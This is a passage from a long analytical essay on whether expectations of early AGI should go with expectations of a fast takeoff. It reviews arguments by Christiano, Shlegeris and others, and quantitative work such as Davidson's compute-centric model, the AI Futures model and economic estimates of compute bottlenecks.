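Here *A* is the level of ability that counts as AGI. The fraction *f* is close to 0 far below that level, one half at that level, and close to 1 far above it. The number *d* sets how abruptly *f* rises. A very large *d* gives Bostrom's sudden switch, and a small *d* gives a gradual takeoff.

Martin set *A* to 4 and kept everything else the same. AGI arrived at time 1.5 in a gradual scenario and after time 2 in the sudden one. He also scaled another pair of runs to match today's economy, which doubles about every 23 years. In the gradual run, output doubled in 9 years, then in 4, then in about 1. In the sudden run, it took 23 years to double, then another 23, then about 1. The same eightfold growth therefore took about 14 years in one case and 47 in the other. (Martin called this use of the model irresponsible, and he had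 tried only two sets of parameters.)

These results agree with Christiano, but Martin recognised that he had made an important assumption by giving both scenarios the same threshold, *A*. Forecasters know roughly how able AI is today and how fast it is improving, but they don't know *A*. If takeoff is gradual, today's weak AI suggests that *A* is high, so the threshold should differ between the two scenarios.

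The table below uses the same equation with invented numbers to show how much this matters. AI's ability today is set to 1, human effort alone multiplies it by about 2.7 each decade, and *d* is 0.5 for the gradual takeoffs.

| Takeoff | Ability needed for AGI | What AI adds to human research effort today | Years until AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden | 4 | Nothing | 14 |
| Gradual | 4 | 18% | 9 |
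| Gradual | 8 | 3% | 15 |

If the threshold is 4, a gradual takeoff brings AGI about five years earlier than a sudden one, as Christiano would expect. But that threshold also implies that AI already adds 18% to human research effort. A forecaster who believes in a gradual takeoff and sees AI adding only about 3% should conclude that the threshold is closer to 8. She would then expect AGI slightly later than if she believed in a sudden takeoff.

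The result depends on the numbers. If the evidence pointed to a threshold of 5, a gradual takeoff would still bring AGI sooner, and if it pointed to 20, AGI would come much later. Martin was not sure there was a rigorous way to weigh the two effects, but he thought Shlegeris was probably right that what people learn from weak AI outweighs the time that useful AI saves.

Yudkowsky made a similar objection when he and Christiano discussed Christiano's essay (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021). He said the essay treated the date when superintelligence becomes reachable as fixed. He thought that date depends on how ability grows as developers add resources, which is part of what the two sides disagree about. On a graph of both views, he said, the slow curve should begin to rise shortly before the fast one peaks, and peak later. Compared with 2021, believers in slow takeoff usually expected AI to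 have a large impact later, not sooner.

Some people have inferred a slow takeoff from an early arrival date, the opposite of the usual pairing. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* (2023) argues that an early AGI makes a slow, continuous takeoff more likely because less spare computing power will have built up by then. This is close to Sandberg's argument from 2010. A critic replied that developers could still greatly increase their use of computing power over the next few years, so a very early AGI would arrive before they had done so and its owners could then expand it quickly. The inference therefore depends on both how much computing power exists and how much of it AI developers already use.

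### What it means to hold difficulty fixed

Ward's title restricts his claim to a given difficulty of AGI. The original title was just "Gradual take-off implies shorter timelines", though the post added "all else being equal". One reader, apparently the AI researcher Steven Byrnes, called this very misleading. One person can consistently expect an explosive takeoff next week, and another a gradual one between 2150 and 2200.

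The same reader doubted that "all else being equal" has a clear meaning here, since worlds with gradual and sudden takeoffs differ in many ways. A comparison could hold fixed total research effort, only human research effort, or the rules people use to decide where to spend money. If total effort is fixed, people do less research as AI does more, and AGI arrives no earlier, whereas if only human effort is fixed, AI's work adds to the total. The reader accepted the claim for a fixed difficulty of AGI, and Ward changed the title.

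Stefan Schubert thought that even the narrower claim had a counterexample. He imagined AGI arriving tomorrow because takeoff is fast. A gradual takeoff could not produce AGI that soon, so in this case the fast takeoff has the shorter timeline. Shah replied that Schubert had compared two different levels of difficulty, since AGI can arrive tomorrow only if people already know enough to build it, while a gradual takeoff would be gradual partly because they don't yet know enough.

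Shah's reply saves Ward's claim but makes it less useful. If difficulty includes everything people still have to learn, then people who disagree about takeoff will usually disagree about difficulty too, so they can't use a claim that holds difficulty fixed to work out whose date is earlier. Christiano's economic definition makes the problem worse, because someone who expects growth to stay normal and then explode two years from now must call the takeoff fast, whatever she thinks will cause it, since there is no time for a four-year doubling first.

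Another commenter used an example to show that the answer depends on which part of the path to AGI the two scenarios share. Suppose AGI would arrive in year 20 in both scenarios without help from early AI. In the gradual scenario, early AI speeds up research, and AGI arrives in year 10 instead.

Suppose instead that an AI half as difficult to build as AGI arrives in year 20 in both scenarios. In the sudden scenario, AGI follows immediately. In the gradual scenario, AGI would take until year 30 without help, but early AI brings it forward to year 25. AGI therefore arrives five years later in the gradual scenario, even though early AI speeds up research as before. Actual forecasters are closer to this situation, because they can see how far weak AI has come but not how much work remains.

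Ward did not think the usual paired forecasts were mistaken. He traced each to a belief about how hard AI is to improve:

- If each improvement in ability is hard to achieve, AI will improve slowly, and AGI will come late after a gradual takeoff. (Ward credited this point to Martin.)
- If explosive growth needs only a low level of ability, AI will reach that level before companies have had time to put it to use, and AGI will come soon and suddenly.

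In both cases, the date and the speed follow from the same belief, and neither is evidence for the other. The threshold could be low because of a key insight or because existing methods need only a little more computing power.

Schubert asked how the difficulty of improvements could make AGI arrive both gradually and late if a gradual takeoff was supposed to bring it sooner. Ward replied that he had used "long" in two senses. Such a takeoff is long by most people's standards, but if improvements are that hard, a sudden takeoff can't happen at all, so the gradual one still comes "sooner than never". His answer is consistent, but it shows that the claim about fixed difficulty can explain little, because the claim compares a forecast with an alternative that the forecaster has already ruled out.

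### Whether pessimism explains the pairing

Heninger suspected that much of the correlation came from mood. He had read a survey in which climate experts who expected severe damage, and had little confidence in efforts to cut emissions, were more opposed to geoengineering, which includes deliberately cooling the planet. He would have expected people with those fears to be more open to other solutions. He guessed that each expert had a general feeling about how bad the future would be and used it to answer every question.

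Heninger wondered whether the same thing happens in AI safety, and listed nine questions on which pessimists seemed to agree. They cover when AGI will arrive, how sudden takeoff will be, how fragile good values are, how hard it is to teach an AI values, and how hard it is to build an AI that accepts correction. He also asked whether minor alignment failures will come before catastrophic ones, and how likely extinction is if nobody solves alignment. The last two questions are how hard it is to design good rules for AI research and how hard to enforce them.

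Some of these answers ought to be correlated, but Heninger thought he would be surprised if all of them were. His evidence was a vague impression and a graph posted by Bensinger, which seemed to show a correlation between answers to two questions about doom but came with a warning that it was out of date and full of errors.

He then spot-checked AI Impacts' 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, looking at three pairs of questions chosen at random. Two of the pairs happen to compare date with speed:

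- He compared the year by which respondents gave human-level AI a 50% chance with the probability that technological progress would be ten times faster two years after it arrived.
- He compared the probability of human-level AI within 20 years with the probability that AI vastly smarter than people would follow within two years.

He saw no correlation in either pair, or in the third, which compared the probability of human-level AI within ten years with the probability that humanity would go extinct after losing control of it.

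Heninger gave this result little weight because these researchers were not AI safety researchers, and he couldn't tell whether they had several detailed models or none at all. He also judged by eye, which would miss a weak correlation. But the result counts a little against his own theory. Machine learning researchers vary in temperament too, so if pessimism alone linked early dates to fast takeoffs, their answers should also show the correlation. A correlation found only among people who think a lot about AI safety would fit better with their sharing arguments or social circles.

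The replies to Heninger mostly defended the correlation between date and speed. Kokotajlo was surprised that people's views on timelines, takeoff and doom were not more strongly correlated. He accepted that a slower takeoff brings AGI sooner by speeding up research, but he thought timelines depend mainly on how much computation is needed to train AGI. The more it takes, he thought, the later AGI arrives and the more gradually AI progresses from its current level to AGI. One reader was sure he had made a slip and asked whether he meant that faster takeoff causes shorter timelines, but he had written what he meant.

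Another reader raised Christiano's argument, which they took to mean that short timelines and fast takeoff should be negatively correlated. Kokotajlo answered that the effect Christiano described was real but too weak to outweigh the reasons for a positive correlation. He also recalled Christiano saying that takeoff would probably be extremely fast if AGI came by 2030. By 2025, Kokotajlo was less sure that the correlation was positive, as his comments on the AI Futures model show.

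His explanation is incomplete, because a higher training requirement delays AGI but does not necessarily slow takeoff. It slows takeoff only if some of the extra difficulty lies between the capability levels where takeoff starts and ends. If AI able to do a fifth of human tasks also becomes harder to build in the same proportion, AGI comes later, but getting from that level to AGI need not take any longer.

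Richard Korzekwa suggested a different source for the correlation. He thought many pessimists expect current research to produce AGI by default, with little warning. This belief would lead someone to expect AGI soon, a fast takeoff and serious difficulty with alignment. But pessimists often also believed that early disasters will change nobody's behaviour, that someone will pour resources into AGI despite serious efforts to stop it, that narrow AI has no strategic importance, and that computing will keep getting cheaper on trend. Korzekwa could not see why the first belief should make people confident of these other views. Kokotajlo agreed that they should correlate only mildly with forecasts of AGI's date and takeoff speed, and that measuring the actual correlation would be a good test for bias.

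A commenter who posts as leogao said his answers were correlated because they came from a single underlying model. He leaned towards short timelines and mostly assumed a fast takeoff. He also thought people who reason well should end up disagreeing on only a few of these questions. He did not expect it to be hard to teach an AI a system of values, and he thought good rules for AI research would be fairly easy to design if nobody had to enforce them. Someone answering from a general sense of doom would probably have been pessimistic about both, though one person's account of his own reasons is weak evidence about other people's.

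*Continuity Assumptions* describes a broader belief of the same kind. Some people divide AI into weak systems that can neither kill everyone nor help much with safety, and strong systems that can do both. They expect trends and safety methods to break down at the boundary between the two. Someone could expect a sharp break in one respect and smooth progress in another, but people who expect a break in one respect tend to expect it in others. Belief in such a boundary is a reason to expect a fast takeoff, but it doesn't indicate how soon AI will reach the boundary.

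### Inference links and shared premises

Christiano and Shlegeris both argue that beliefs about takeoff should inform beliefs about timelines. If a forecaster studies the history of inventions and becomes convinced that takeoff will be slow, Christiano's argument gives her a reason to expect AGI earlier, while Shlegeris's gives her a reason to expect it later. Only Shlegeris's argument can explain why short timelines are usually paired with fast takeoff.

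Ward's two explanations, Kokotajlo's training requirement and Korzekwa's belief about falling into AGI are shared premises. Heninger's general pessimism is neither.

Shlegeris's inference also works only while forecasters are unsure how difficult AGI is. If our forecaster knew exactly how much research remained, she could learn nothing more about the date from today's weak AI. Only Christiano's effect would be left, and she would expect a slow takeoff to bring AGI sooner. So among forecasters who agree about difficulty, those with shorter timelines should, if anything, expect a slower takeoff. If they expected a faster one instead, something else would have to explain it, such as mood, group loyalty or a belief about insights.

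Shlegeris's inference can also apply to someone who believes in key insights. In a comment on his model, Martin wrote that people at Yudkowsky's institute expected a sudden takeoff because they thought AGI was likely to depend on a few new key insights. Someone who expects a sudden takeoff for this reason can't treat the weakness of today's AI as evidence that AGI is far away, which is one of the main arguments for a late date. She may therefore expect AGI earlier than a believer in slow takeoff, even without a positive reason to think it is close.

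## 2023 to 2026: forecasting models driven by training difficulty

Davidson's 2023 model offers a test of Kokotajlo's suggestion that training difficulty drives both forecasts. Davidson assumes that developers will reach AGI without key insights, by enlarging and refining existing methods, and that better algorithms simply reduce the computation needed. Yet when he lowers the training requirement, AGI arrives sooner and takeoff gets faster.

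### Distance divided by speed

Davidson started from Cotra's 2020 forecast, which estimated the training requirement by comparing AI with the human brain. His median estimate of the computation needed to train AGI is 1e36 FLOP (10^36 arithmetic operations), assuming that developers have the algorithms of 2020 and a few years to experiment with that much computing power. His full report for Open Philanthropy mentions an existing training run of 3e24 FLOP, roughly 300 billion times smaller.

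Developers can close that distance by finding better algorithms, buying chips that do more work per dollar, or spending more dollars. Together these give the effective compute of a training run:

effective compute = quality of algorithms × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

Davidson mainly uses "takeoff" to mean the step from AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can do all of them. He estimates how much more effective compute the second kind of AI needs (the difficulty gap) and divides it by the speed at which effective compute grows to get the length of takeoff. His best guess is that the gap is 10,000-fold, or four orders of magnitude, but he considers anything from one to eight orders plausible.

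Davidson admits that the evidence for the size of the gap is weak. Training GPT-3 took about 300 times as much computation as training its predecessor, GPT-2. He guesses that two more improvements of that size might take AI from 20% of tasks to all of them, which implies a gap of about five orders of magnitude. Brain size suggests a smaller gap. In people, a 10% larger brain goes with about 5 extra IQ points. If that relationship held, a tenfold larger brain would add about 120 points, which seems enough to cross the gap. A model ten times larger needs perhaps 100 times more training computation, so this implies a gap of two orders of magnitude.

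In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson also compares humans with chimpanzees, but uses the comparison to support a different conclusion from Yudkowsky's. Human brains have about three times as many connections as chimpanzee brains. If a chimpanzee could not quite do 20% of human tasks even after evolving for them, a model three times larger might be enough to go from 20% to 100%. That would take about ten times more training computation. The leap from chimpanzees to humans is then evidence that the gap is narrow and that developers can cross it by scaling, without a new insight.

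However, these comparisons treat intelligence as a single scale, and AI is much better at some tasks than at others. Davidson thinks people may have automated more than 80% of the cognitive tasks of 1700, when most people farmed, using methods that came nowhere near automating the rest. AI might likewise do 20% of today's tasks long before it can do them all. Training may also cost far more for some tasks. If an AI must work for a month on each training example instead of ten seconds, training costs about 100,000 times as much.

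In his slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, Davidson estimates takeoff speed by adjusting the previous decade's growth rate. The effective compute of the largest training runs had grown by about one order of magnitude a year, with 0.5 coming from higher spending, 0.1 from cheaper computation and 0.4 from better algorithms. During takeoff, he expected spending to contribute only 0.3, because budgets and chip supplies have limits. He expected the other two contributions to double, to 0.2 and 0.8, because AI would do part of the research. The total is 1.3 orders of magnitude a year.

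| Davidson's case | Difficulty gap, in orders of magnitude | Growth in effective compute, in orders a year | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 3.5 | 1.3 | About 3 years |
| Aggressive | 1 | 2 | Half a year |
| Conservative | 8 | 0.5 | 16 years |

The longest takeoff is 32 times as long as the shortest. The gap accounts for a factor of eight and the speed for a factor of four. Progress is smooth in all three cases.

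### Automating research along the way

In a simplified version of the model, automation speeds up research because people can concentrate on the tasks AI hasn't taken over. If AI takes over half of all research tasks, research goes twice as fast. More generally, if a share *x* of the tasks remains for people, research goes 1/*x* times as fast as it would without AI.

Takeoff starts when *x* is 0.8. If research stayed at its original speed, getting from there to zero would take 0.8 units of time. If the speed is 1/*x*, it takes 0.8²/2, or 0.32 units. Automation therefore makes takeoff 2.5 times shorter, and Davidson's full simulation gives about the same ratio. (The effect could be larger if AI workers vastly outnumber the people they replace, depending on the bottlenecks.)

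The full report is more cautious than the slides about how fast algorithms improve. With a gap of four orders of magnitude, a rough calculation without automation gives a takeoff of about eight years. Simulating human investment in more detail lengthens this to twelve years, and adding automation shortens it to five. Help from AI systems short of AGI also brings AGI forward by about six years. A forecaster who thinks AI will be good at AI research therefore has a reason to expect both earlier AGI and a faster takeoff, whatever she believes about the training requirement.

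### What happens when AGI is easier to train

To allow for uncertainty, Davidson ran the model 10,000 times with randomly chosen inputs. He then did the same with a median training requirement of 1e31 FLOP instead of 1e36, or 100,000 times less compute. The table combines these simulations with his personal estimates, which also account for factors the model leaves out.

| | Median requirement of 1e36 FLOP | Median requirement of 1e31 FLOP |
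|---|---|---|
| Median year in which AI could automate all cognitive tasks (simulated) | 2043 | 2033 |
| Median length of takeoff (simulated) | 2.9 years | 1.7 years |
| Chance of takeoff in under 1 year (personal estimate) | About 25% | About 40% |
| Chance of takeoff in under 3 years (personal estimate) | About 50% | About 70% |
| Chance of takeoff in under 10 years (personal estimate) | About 80% | About 90% |

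Two forecasters who disagreed only about the training requirement would therefore disagree about both timelines and takeoff speed, even if neither inferred one forecast from the other or believed that anything fundamental was missing.

The result depends on which starting point is used to measure takeoff, though. If takeoff runs from AI that could automate 20% of AI research to AI that could automate all of it, the lower requirement shortens the median only from 4.3 years to 3.7. The chance of completing that takeoff within 2.2 years is 20% in both sets of simulations. Low training difficulty therefore helps explain why people expect AI to spread through the general economy's tasks both early and fast much better than it explains why they expect the automation of AI research to finish quickly once it has begun.

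Davidson's personal estimates also leave some room for key insights. He added about ten percentage points to the simulated chance of a takeoff in under a year, mostly because AI's abilities might jump. He estimated about a 6% chance of a jump, somewhere around the human level, worth more than ten years of earlier progress.

### Why a high requirement goes with a wide gap

A low training requirement limits how wide the gap can be, while a high one allows a wide gap but does not guarantee it. Davidson thought that even a training run of about 1e27 FLOP, 300 times larger than the biggest so far, would not produce AI that could do 20% of cognitive tasks. On that view, the gap is less than nine orders of magnitude if AGI needs 1e36 FLOP, and less than four if it needs only 1e31.

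A more direct reason is that training on long tasks takes more compute. If AGI must learn from tasks that take months, its training requirement is high. AI could probably still learn a fifth of the economy's tasks from much shorter examples, so the gap between the two requirements is also wide.

If AGI is easy to train, developers could also cross the gap faster, because takeoff would start early, while they still have most of their room to use a larger share of the world's AI chips. When Davidson wrote, the largest training run used so few of these chips that developers could increase their share by three or four orders of magnitude. He expected this room to shrink to one or two orders of magnitude by 2030. A developer that triples its share every year gains an order of magnitude in about two years, even if the world makes no more chips.

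This quantifies an objection to Sandberg's argument that an early AGI would arrive more gradually because little spare hardware would exist. Fewer chips may exist in the early case, but developers can still take over a larger share of them. Having fewer chips makes an early takeoff slower than a late one, while having more room to increase their share makes it faster, so whether short timelines go with fast takeoff depends on which effect is stronger.

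Davidson also built part of the link into the simulations by specifying a medium-strength correlation between the training requirement and the gap, and another between low requirements and fast growth in investment. He suspects he made his correlations too strong. His results therefore show what these beliefs imply but are not independent evidence for them.

The link also came partly from how weak AI was at the time. Whenever the inputs implied that AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research, the program kept the training requirement and redrew the other inputs. A low requirement with a wide gap often implies this, because AI able to do 20% of tasks would then need little computation. Redrawing the inputs cut the median gap from 4 orders of magnitude to 3.3. The program thus applies Shlegeris's inference numerically, using AI's weakness at the time to rule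 out AGI that arrives both early and gradually. Davidson's simulations therefore link short timelines to fast takeoff through both a shared premise and an inference from one to the other.

### Separating the requirement from the gap

A higher training requirement delays AGI, but if the requirement stays the same, a wider gap brings AGI forward because useful AI arrives earlier and helps for longer. In Davidson's model, narrowing the gap enough to shorten takeoff by two years delayed AGI by three years.

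To separate the two effects, take a made-up case in which effective compute grows by one order of magnitude a year until AI can do 20% of tasks, and by 1.3 orders a year after that.

| Orders of magnitude from today's AI to AGI | Size of the difficulty gap, in orders | Years until AGI | Years of takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4 | 11.1 | 3.1 |
| 7 | 2 | 6.5 | 1.5 |
| 7 | 4 | 6.1 | 3.1 |
| 12 | 0.5 | 11.9 | 0.4 |

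AGI is easier and the gap is narrower in the second row than in the top row, which gives the usual pairing of short timelines and fast takeoff. In the row with a distance of 7 and a gap of 4, AGI is as easy as in the second row but the gap is as wide as in the top row, so AGI comes five years sooner than in the top row with no change in takeoff. The bottom row has the latest AGI and the fastest takeoff. Low training difficulty therefore links the two forecasts only if it also narrows the gap or lets developers cross it faster.

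A commenter in a forum discussion of these terms gave a more concrete version of the bottom row. In this example, progress is smooth throughout and nobody makes a discovery. AI that begins to transform the world needs 3e33 FLOP, and superintelligence needs 1e34. Both systems arrive late because both numbers are enormous. Takeoff is still fast because superintelligence needs only about 3.3 times as much compute, an increase the commenter supposed developers would achieve in a year.

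The same commenter thought a smooth, short takeoff ending in superintelligence before 2029 was fairly likely. Someone who had made exactly that prediction in 2000 would have combined long timelines with a fast takeoff. A forecaster can therefore move from an unusual combination to the usual one just by holding the same view for 25 years. (Another participant wanted to reserve "long timelines" for more than 50 years, which would avoid some of this confusion.)

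### The easiest and hardest tasks

A critic who examined the model's code objected to how it distributes difficulty across tasks. Davidson enters only the requirement for AGI, *T*, and the gap, *G*, and a fixed formula calculates the other requirements from them. The requirement is *T*/*G* for AI that can do 20% of tasks and *T*/*G*^1.36 for AI that can do 5%.

Suppose a forecaster decides that the hardest tasks are 1,000 times harder to automate than she had thought, but keeps her estimate for the first 20%. She raises *T* from 1e36 to 1e39 and *G* from 1e4 to 1e7. AI able to do 20% of tasks still needs 1e32 FLOP, but AI able to do 5% now needs about a twelfth as much computation as before, although she has learned nothing about easy tasks. Davidson assumes that investors recognise AI's potential when it can do 6% of tasks, so they now start to invest heavily about two and a half years sooner.

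The critic rewrote the formula so that the easiest tasks no longer depended on the hardest, which lengthened takeoff in this example from 8.6 years to 11. The critic also tried the opposite case, in which some trick turns AI able to do 20% of tasks into AGI almost immediately. This trick brings AGI forward by a little over a year in the original model and by 3.4 years in the revised one. Takeoff lasts less than a year in both.

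Correcting the formula therefore seems to strengthen the link between short timelines and fast takeoff. Making the hardest tasks harder now slows takeoff more, and an artificially early rush of investment no longer brings AGI forward. AGI also arrives sooner than it did under the old formula if those tasks are made easier. But the correction is debatable, and the critic credits Davidson with the reply that if the harder tasks are close together in difficulty, the easier ones may well be too.

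The trick in the second case is a key insight, since one discovery supplies nearly all of the missing ability. Davidson's model represents it as a very small gap, and it would represent AI that improves smoothly but steeply in the same way. So the model shows that short timelines and fast takeoff can occur together without a key insight, but it can't show whether people who expect such a gap are thinking of steep scaling or of a discovery.

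The critic's broader objection is to Davidson's claim that a slower takeoff brings AGI sooner if the training requirement stays the same. A user of the model can widen the gap without changing any other input, but whatever widens the gap in reality may also delay AGI in other ways. For example, if AI is hard to fit into existing work, it may perform poorly on the later tasks and also contribute less to research. When the critic changed several inputs together to represent this, takeoff became slower and AGI came later, even with the same training requirement. This weakens the main effect in the model that works against the usual pairing of short timelines with fast takeoff, but it doesn't show how often such obstacles occur together.

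### Date and speed in the AI Futures model

Computing power and algorithms have improved faster than Davidson expected. According to the AI Futures Project, his model originally predicted AGI in 2040 with the inputs he chose, but with newer data its median is in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Faster growth in effective compute also shortens takeoff if it continues while developers cross the gap. Expecting faster progress can therefore lead people to forecast both earlier AGI and a faster takeoff, even if they agree on how difficult AGI is.

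The AI Futures Project's own model, released in December 2025, estimates the training requirement from METR's measurements of time horizons rather than from the human brain. An AI's time horizon is the length of the coding tasks it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long they take a person. The modellers extend the trend in time horizons to the length they consider sufficient for an automated coder, an AI that could replace all the coding staff of a project trying to build AGI. They then estimate how long it takes to get from an automated coder to an AI that matches the best human researchers, and from that to superintelligence.

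Early dates go with fast takeoffs in the model's runs partly because the modellers linked progress in coding to progress in research taste, which is skill in choosing experiments and learning from them. Comments on *AI futures timelines and takeoff model Dec 2025 update* (2025) suggest another cause. A reader changed an input that controls whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the one before. This should mainly affect when the automated coder arrives, but the time from then to superintelligence also rose, from 2.7 years to more than 4. One of the modellers suspected that takeoff slowed because the coder arrived later, when computing power grows more slowly in the model.

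To test this, the modeller delayed the automated coder by changing different inputs. Changing one moved the coder's arrival to January 2040 and superintelligence to March 2044. Changing another gave December 2039 and February 2044, so takeoff lasted four years and two months in both cases. The modeller added that these inputs could also affect takeoff by changing how efficiently AI does coding work, but guessed that growth in computing power mattered more.

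In this model, a later AGI date can slow takeoff even if nothing else about AI is different. This inference link does not depend on insights or training difficulty. It also explains part of Kokotajlo's doubt about the correlation. He was considering how much computing power will have accumulated by a late date, while the modeller's explanation concerns how fast computing power will still be growing. A late AGI would probably come with a larger stock of computing power and slower growth, so the direction of the link depends on which matters more for takeoff.

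Forethought, a research group, gave two other reasons in January 2026 for expecting longer timelines to bring a slower takeoff:

- AI can speed up its own progress by improving software, designing better chips or producing more chips. These processes run at different speeds, and AI will probably automate the faster ones earlier. An early takeoff would therefore depend mostly on software, while a late one would be more likely to depend on building chips.
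- If timelines are long, each small improvement in intelligence is probably harder, slower or more expensive, as in Ward's account of the usual pairing.

The second reason extends Davidson's argument beyond training costs. It holds whether the improvements are few or many, as long as all of them become harder. Forethought presented these ideas in a rough research note and did not measure their effects.

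The AI Futures Project's revisions show how timeline and takeoff forecasts can move together. With typical inputs, its earlier model predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027, while the new one predicts it in December 2031 and a slower takeoff afterwards. About two of the five years of delay came from assuming that AI's early contributions to research have less effect. The modellers forecast a slower takeoff mainly because they had a new way of estimating how fast AI's research taste improves. They made neither change because they had decided that AGI needs more key insights.

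But when the forecasters adjusted the new model's results by judgement, they predicted a later automated coder and a faster takeoff. Eli Lifland, one of the modellers, moved his median date for an automated coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, because the model might contain mistakes and AI might run short of training data. He also raised from 43% to 60% his probability that superintelligence would follow within three years, partly because the model leaves out AI's help with designing and making chips. Kokotajlo also made his date a year later and shifted his estimate towards a faster takeoff.

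## 2023 to 2026: economic bottlenecks and returns to intelligence

A forecaster who has estimated how far AI has to go must still estimate how much AI can speed up its own development. That depends on the two remaining premises, which concern whether research needs things that AI can't supply, such as chips for experiments, and how much more research a better AI would get done. Economists and forecasters have recently tried to measure both. Either could change the expected date of AGI, the expected speed of takeoff, or both.

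### When only one input grows

Economists describe bottlenecks with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. The main inputs to AI research are cognitive labour (thinking by people or AI) and hardware for experiments. Suppose the two have equal weight, and AI increases cognitive labour 100-fold while hardware stays fixed.

If the inputs are perfect substitutes, output is their average, so it rises (100 + 1)/2 = 50.5-fold. At an elasticity of 1, output is the square root of their product and rises 10-fold. At an elasticity of 0.5, it rises only 2/(1 + 1/100) = 1.98-fold, and no amount of extra labour could more than double it. For an elasticity *σ* other than 1, with labour *L* and hardware *H* measured relative to today, the formula is:

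output = (½*L*^*ρ* + ½*H*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = 1 − 1/*σ*

Any elasticity below 1 puts a ceiling on output when hardware is fixed.

| Elasticity | Output with 100 times the labour | Output with 100,000 times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 3.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 6.0 | 20 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 7.7 | 66 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 10 | 316 | None |
| Perfect substitutes | 50.5 | About 50,000 | None |

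Bottlenecks can affect both when AGI arrives and what follows, but not equally. In another invented example, AGI is ten years away at today's pace of research. AI multiplies cognitive labour by 10 after five years, and by 100 once AGI arrives. Hardware stays fixed throughout.

| Elasticity | Years until AGI | Time AGI needs to do ten years of research at today's pace |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.8 | 5 years |
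| 1 | 6.6 | 1 year |
| Perfect substitutes | 5.9 | 10 weeks |

A forecaster who stops believing in bottlenecks would expect AGI up to two years sooner and much faster progress afterwards. Weak bottlenecks are therefore a shared premise of short timelines and fast takeoff, but they matter far more for takeoff speed. If AI doesn't help researchers before AGI, bottlenecks don't affect when AGI arrives.

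### Whether cognitive labour can replace chips

Epoch AI once pointed to an elasticity of substitution of 0.7 between labour and capital in American manufacturing. If AI research were similar, progress on the same hardware could never be more than about six times as fast as today, and an intelligence explosion driven by software alone would soon end.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between computing power and researchers in AI research itself. This is the percentage by which computing power per researcher rises when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing. They used 27 observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each for one company in one year. Over that period computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If chips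 can easily replace researchers, companies should have responded by using much more computing power per researcher.

This method gave an elasticity of 2.58, which means that cognitive labour and computing power can easily replace each other. But larger AI models may need larger experiments. When Whitfill and Wu counted experiments near the size of the largest training runs, instead of raw computing power, they estimated −0.10. Their model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

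The two estimates have opposite implications. If the elasticity is above 1, software alone could cause an explosion, provided the returns to research are high enough. If it is below 1, software alone could do so only if each discovery made later ones so much easier that a fixed team of human researchers would eventually cause an explosion too. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible.

Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much for research as for training. This implies that the number of large experiments never changed, and they warn that the assumption could make the second estimate badly wrong. The ratio may also be wrong. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and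 development computing in 2024 and final training runs only 10%. A wrong ratio would not affect the estimates if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did. Whitfill and Wu also co-wrote the 2026 paper, which calls their earlier findings inconclusive.

The first estimate also depends on how Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing. When they used a different method, the estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe this result as similar, but it is below the threshold of 1. The practical difference could still be small, because with equal weights an elasticity of 0.89 allows research to go about 300 times faster before it reaches the ceiling.

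Davidson's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) gives reasons to expect weak bottlenecks. Studies of other industries often cover cases in which the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold, whereas a software intelligence explosion would raise it by several orders of magnitude. Those studies also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster.

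His most important argument is about experiments. If algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments on the same chips, so the supposedly fixed input grows too. A sceptic could reply that only experiments close to the size of the largest training runs matter. But over the previous decade, the largest runs grew faster than the world's supply of chips, so the world could run fewer such experiments each year, yet algorithmic progress did not slow down. This is good evidence against an elasticity near zero, at which no number of extra researchers could have made up for the lost experiments. It is weaker evidence against an elasticity of 0.7, since the number of researchers was growing quickly.

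Davidson also doubts that the speed-up from unlimited superintelligent researchers would be capped below 10-fold, and is sceptical even of a 30-fold cap. He therefore thinks the elasticity is most likely between about 0.83 and 1, which would leave the early stages of an explosion largely unaffected. He gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute will rise at least 100,000-fold within a year on fixed hardware.

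A commenter pointed out that any such ceiling depends on the starting point. If a company had today's chips but only one researcher, who thought ten times more slowly than usual, the same formula would imply that a vast number of superintelligent AIs could speed up that person's progress only about 30-fold. The ceilings in the table assume that labour and hardware have equal weight today, which nobody has established.

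### When better software speeds up software research

Even if bottlenecks are weak, AI research may not accelerate, because ideas also become harder to find. In 2013 Yudkowsky asked both sides to write down the returns they assumed, and a standard economic model provides a simple way to do so.

Let *A* be the quality of AI software, measured so that doubling it lets the same chips do twice as much cognitive work, and let *R* be research effort. The growth rate of *A* is proportional to *R*^*λ* × *A*^(−*β*), where *λ* is the return to research effort and *β* is the rate at which ideas get harder to find. The return *λ* is below 1 if researchers working at the same time duplicate each other's work.

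Once AI does all the research on fixed hardware, *R* grows in proportion to *A*, so the growth rate is proportional to *A*^(*λ*−*β*). Each doubling of software quality multiplies the time needed for the next by 2^(*β*−*λ*), so progress accelerates only if *λ* is greater than *β*. If *λ* is 0.6, each doubling takes about 7% less time than the last when *β* is 0.5, and about 7% more when *β* is 0.7.

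Just above the threshold, progress accelerates slowly at first. If each doubling of software performance takes 7% less time than the last, software must improve about a thousandfold before the pace of progress doubles. The speed of research when AI first takes it over may therefore matter more for the next few years than whether research is accelerating.

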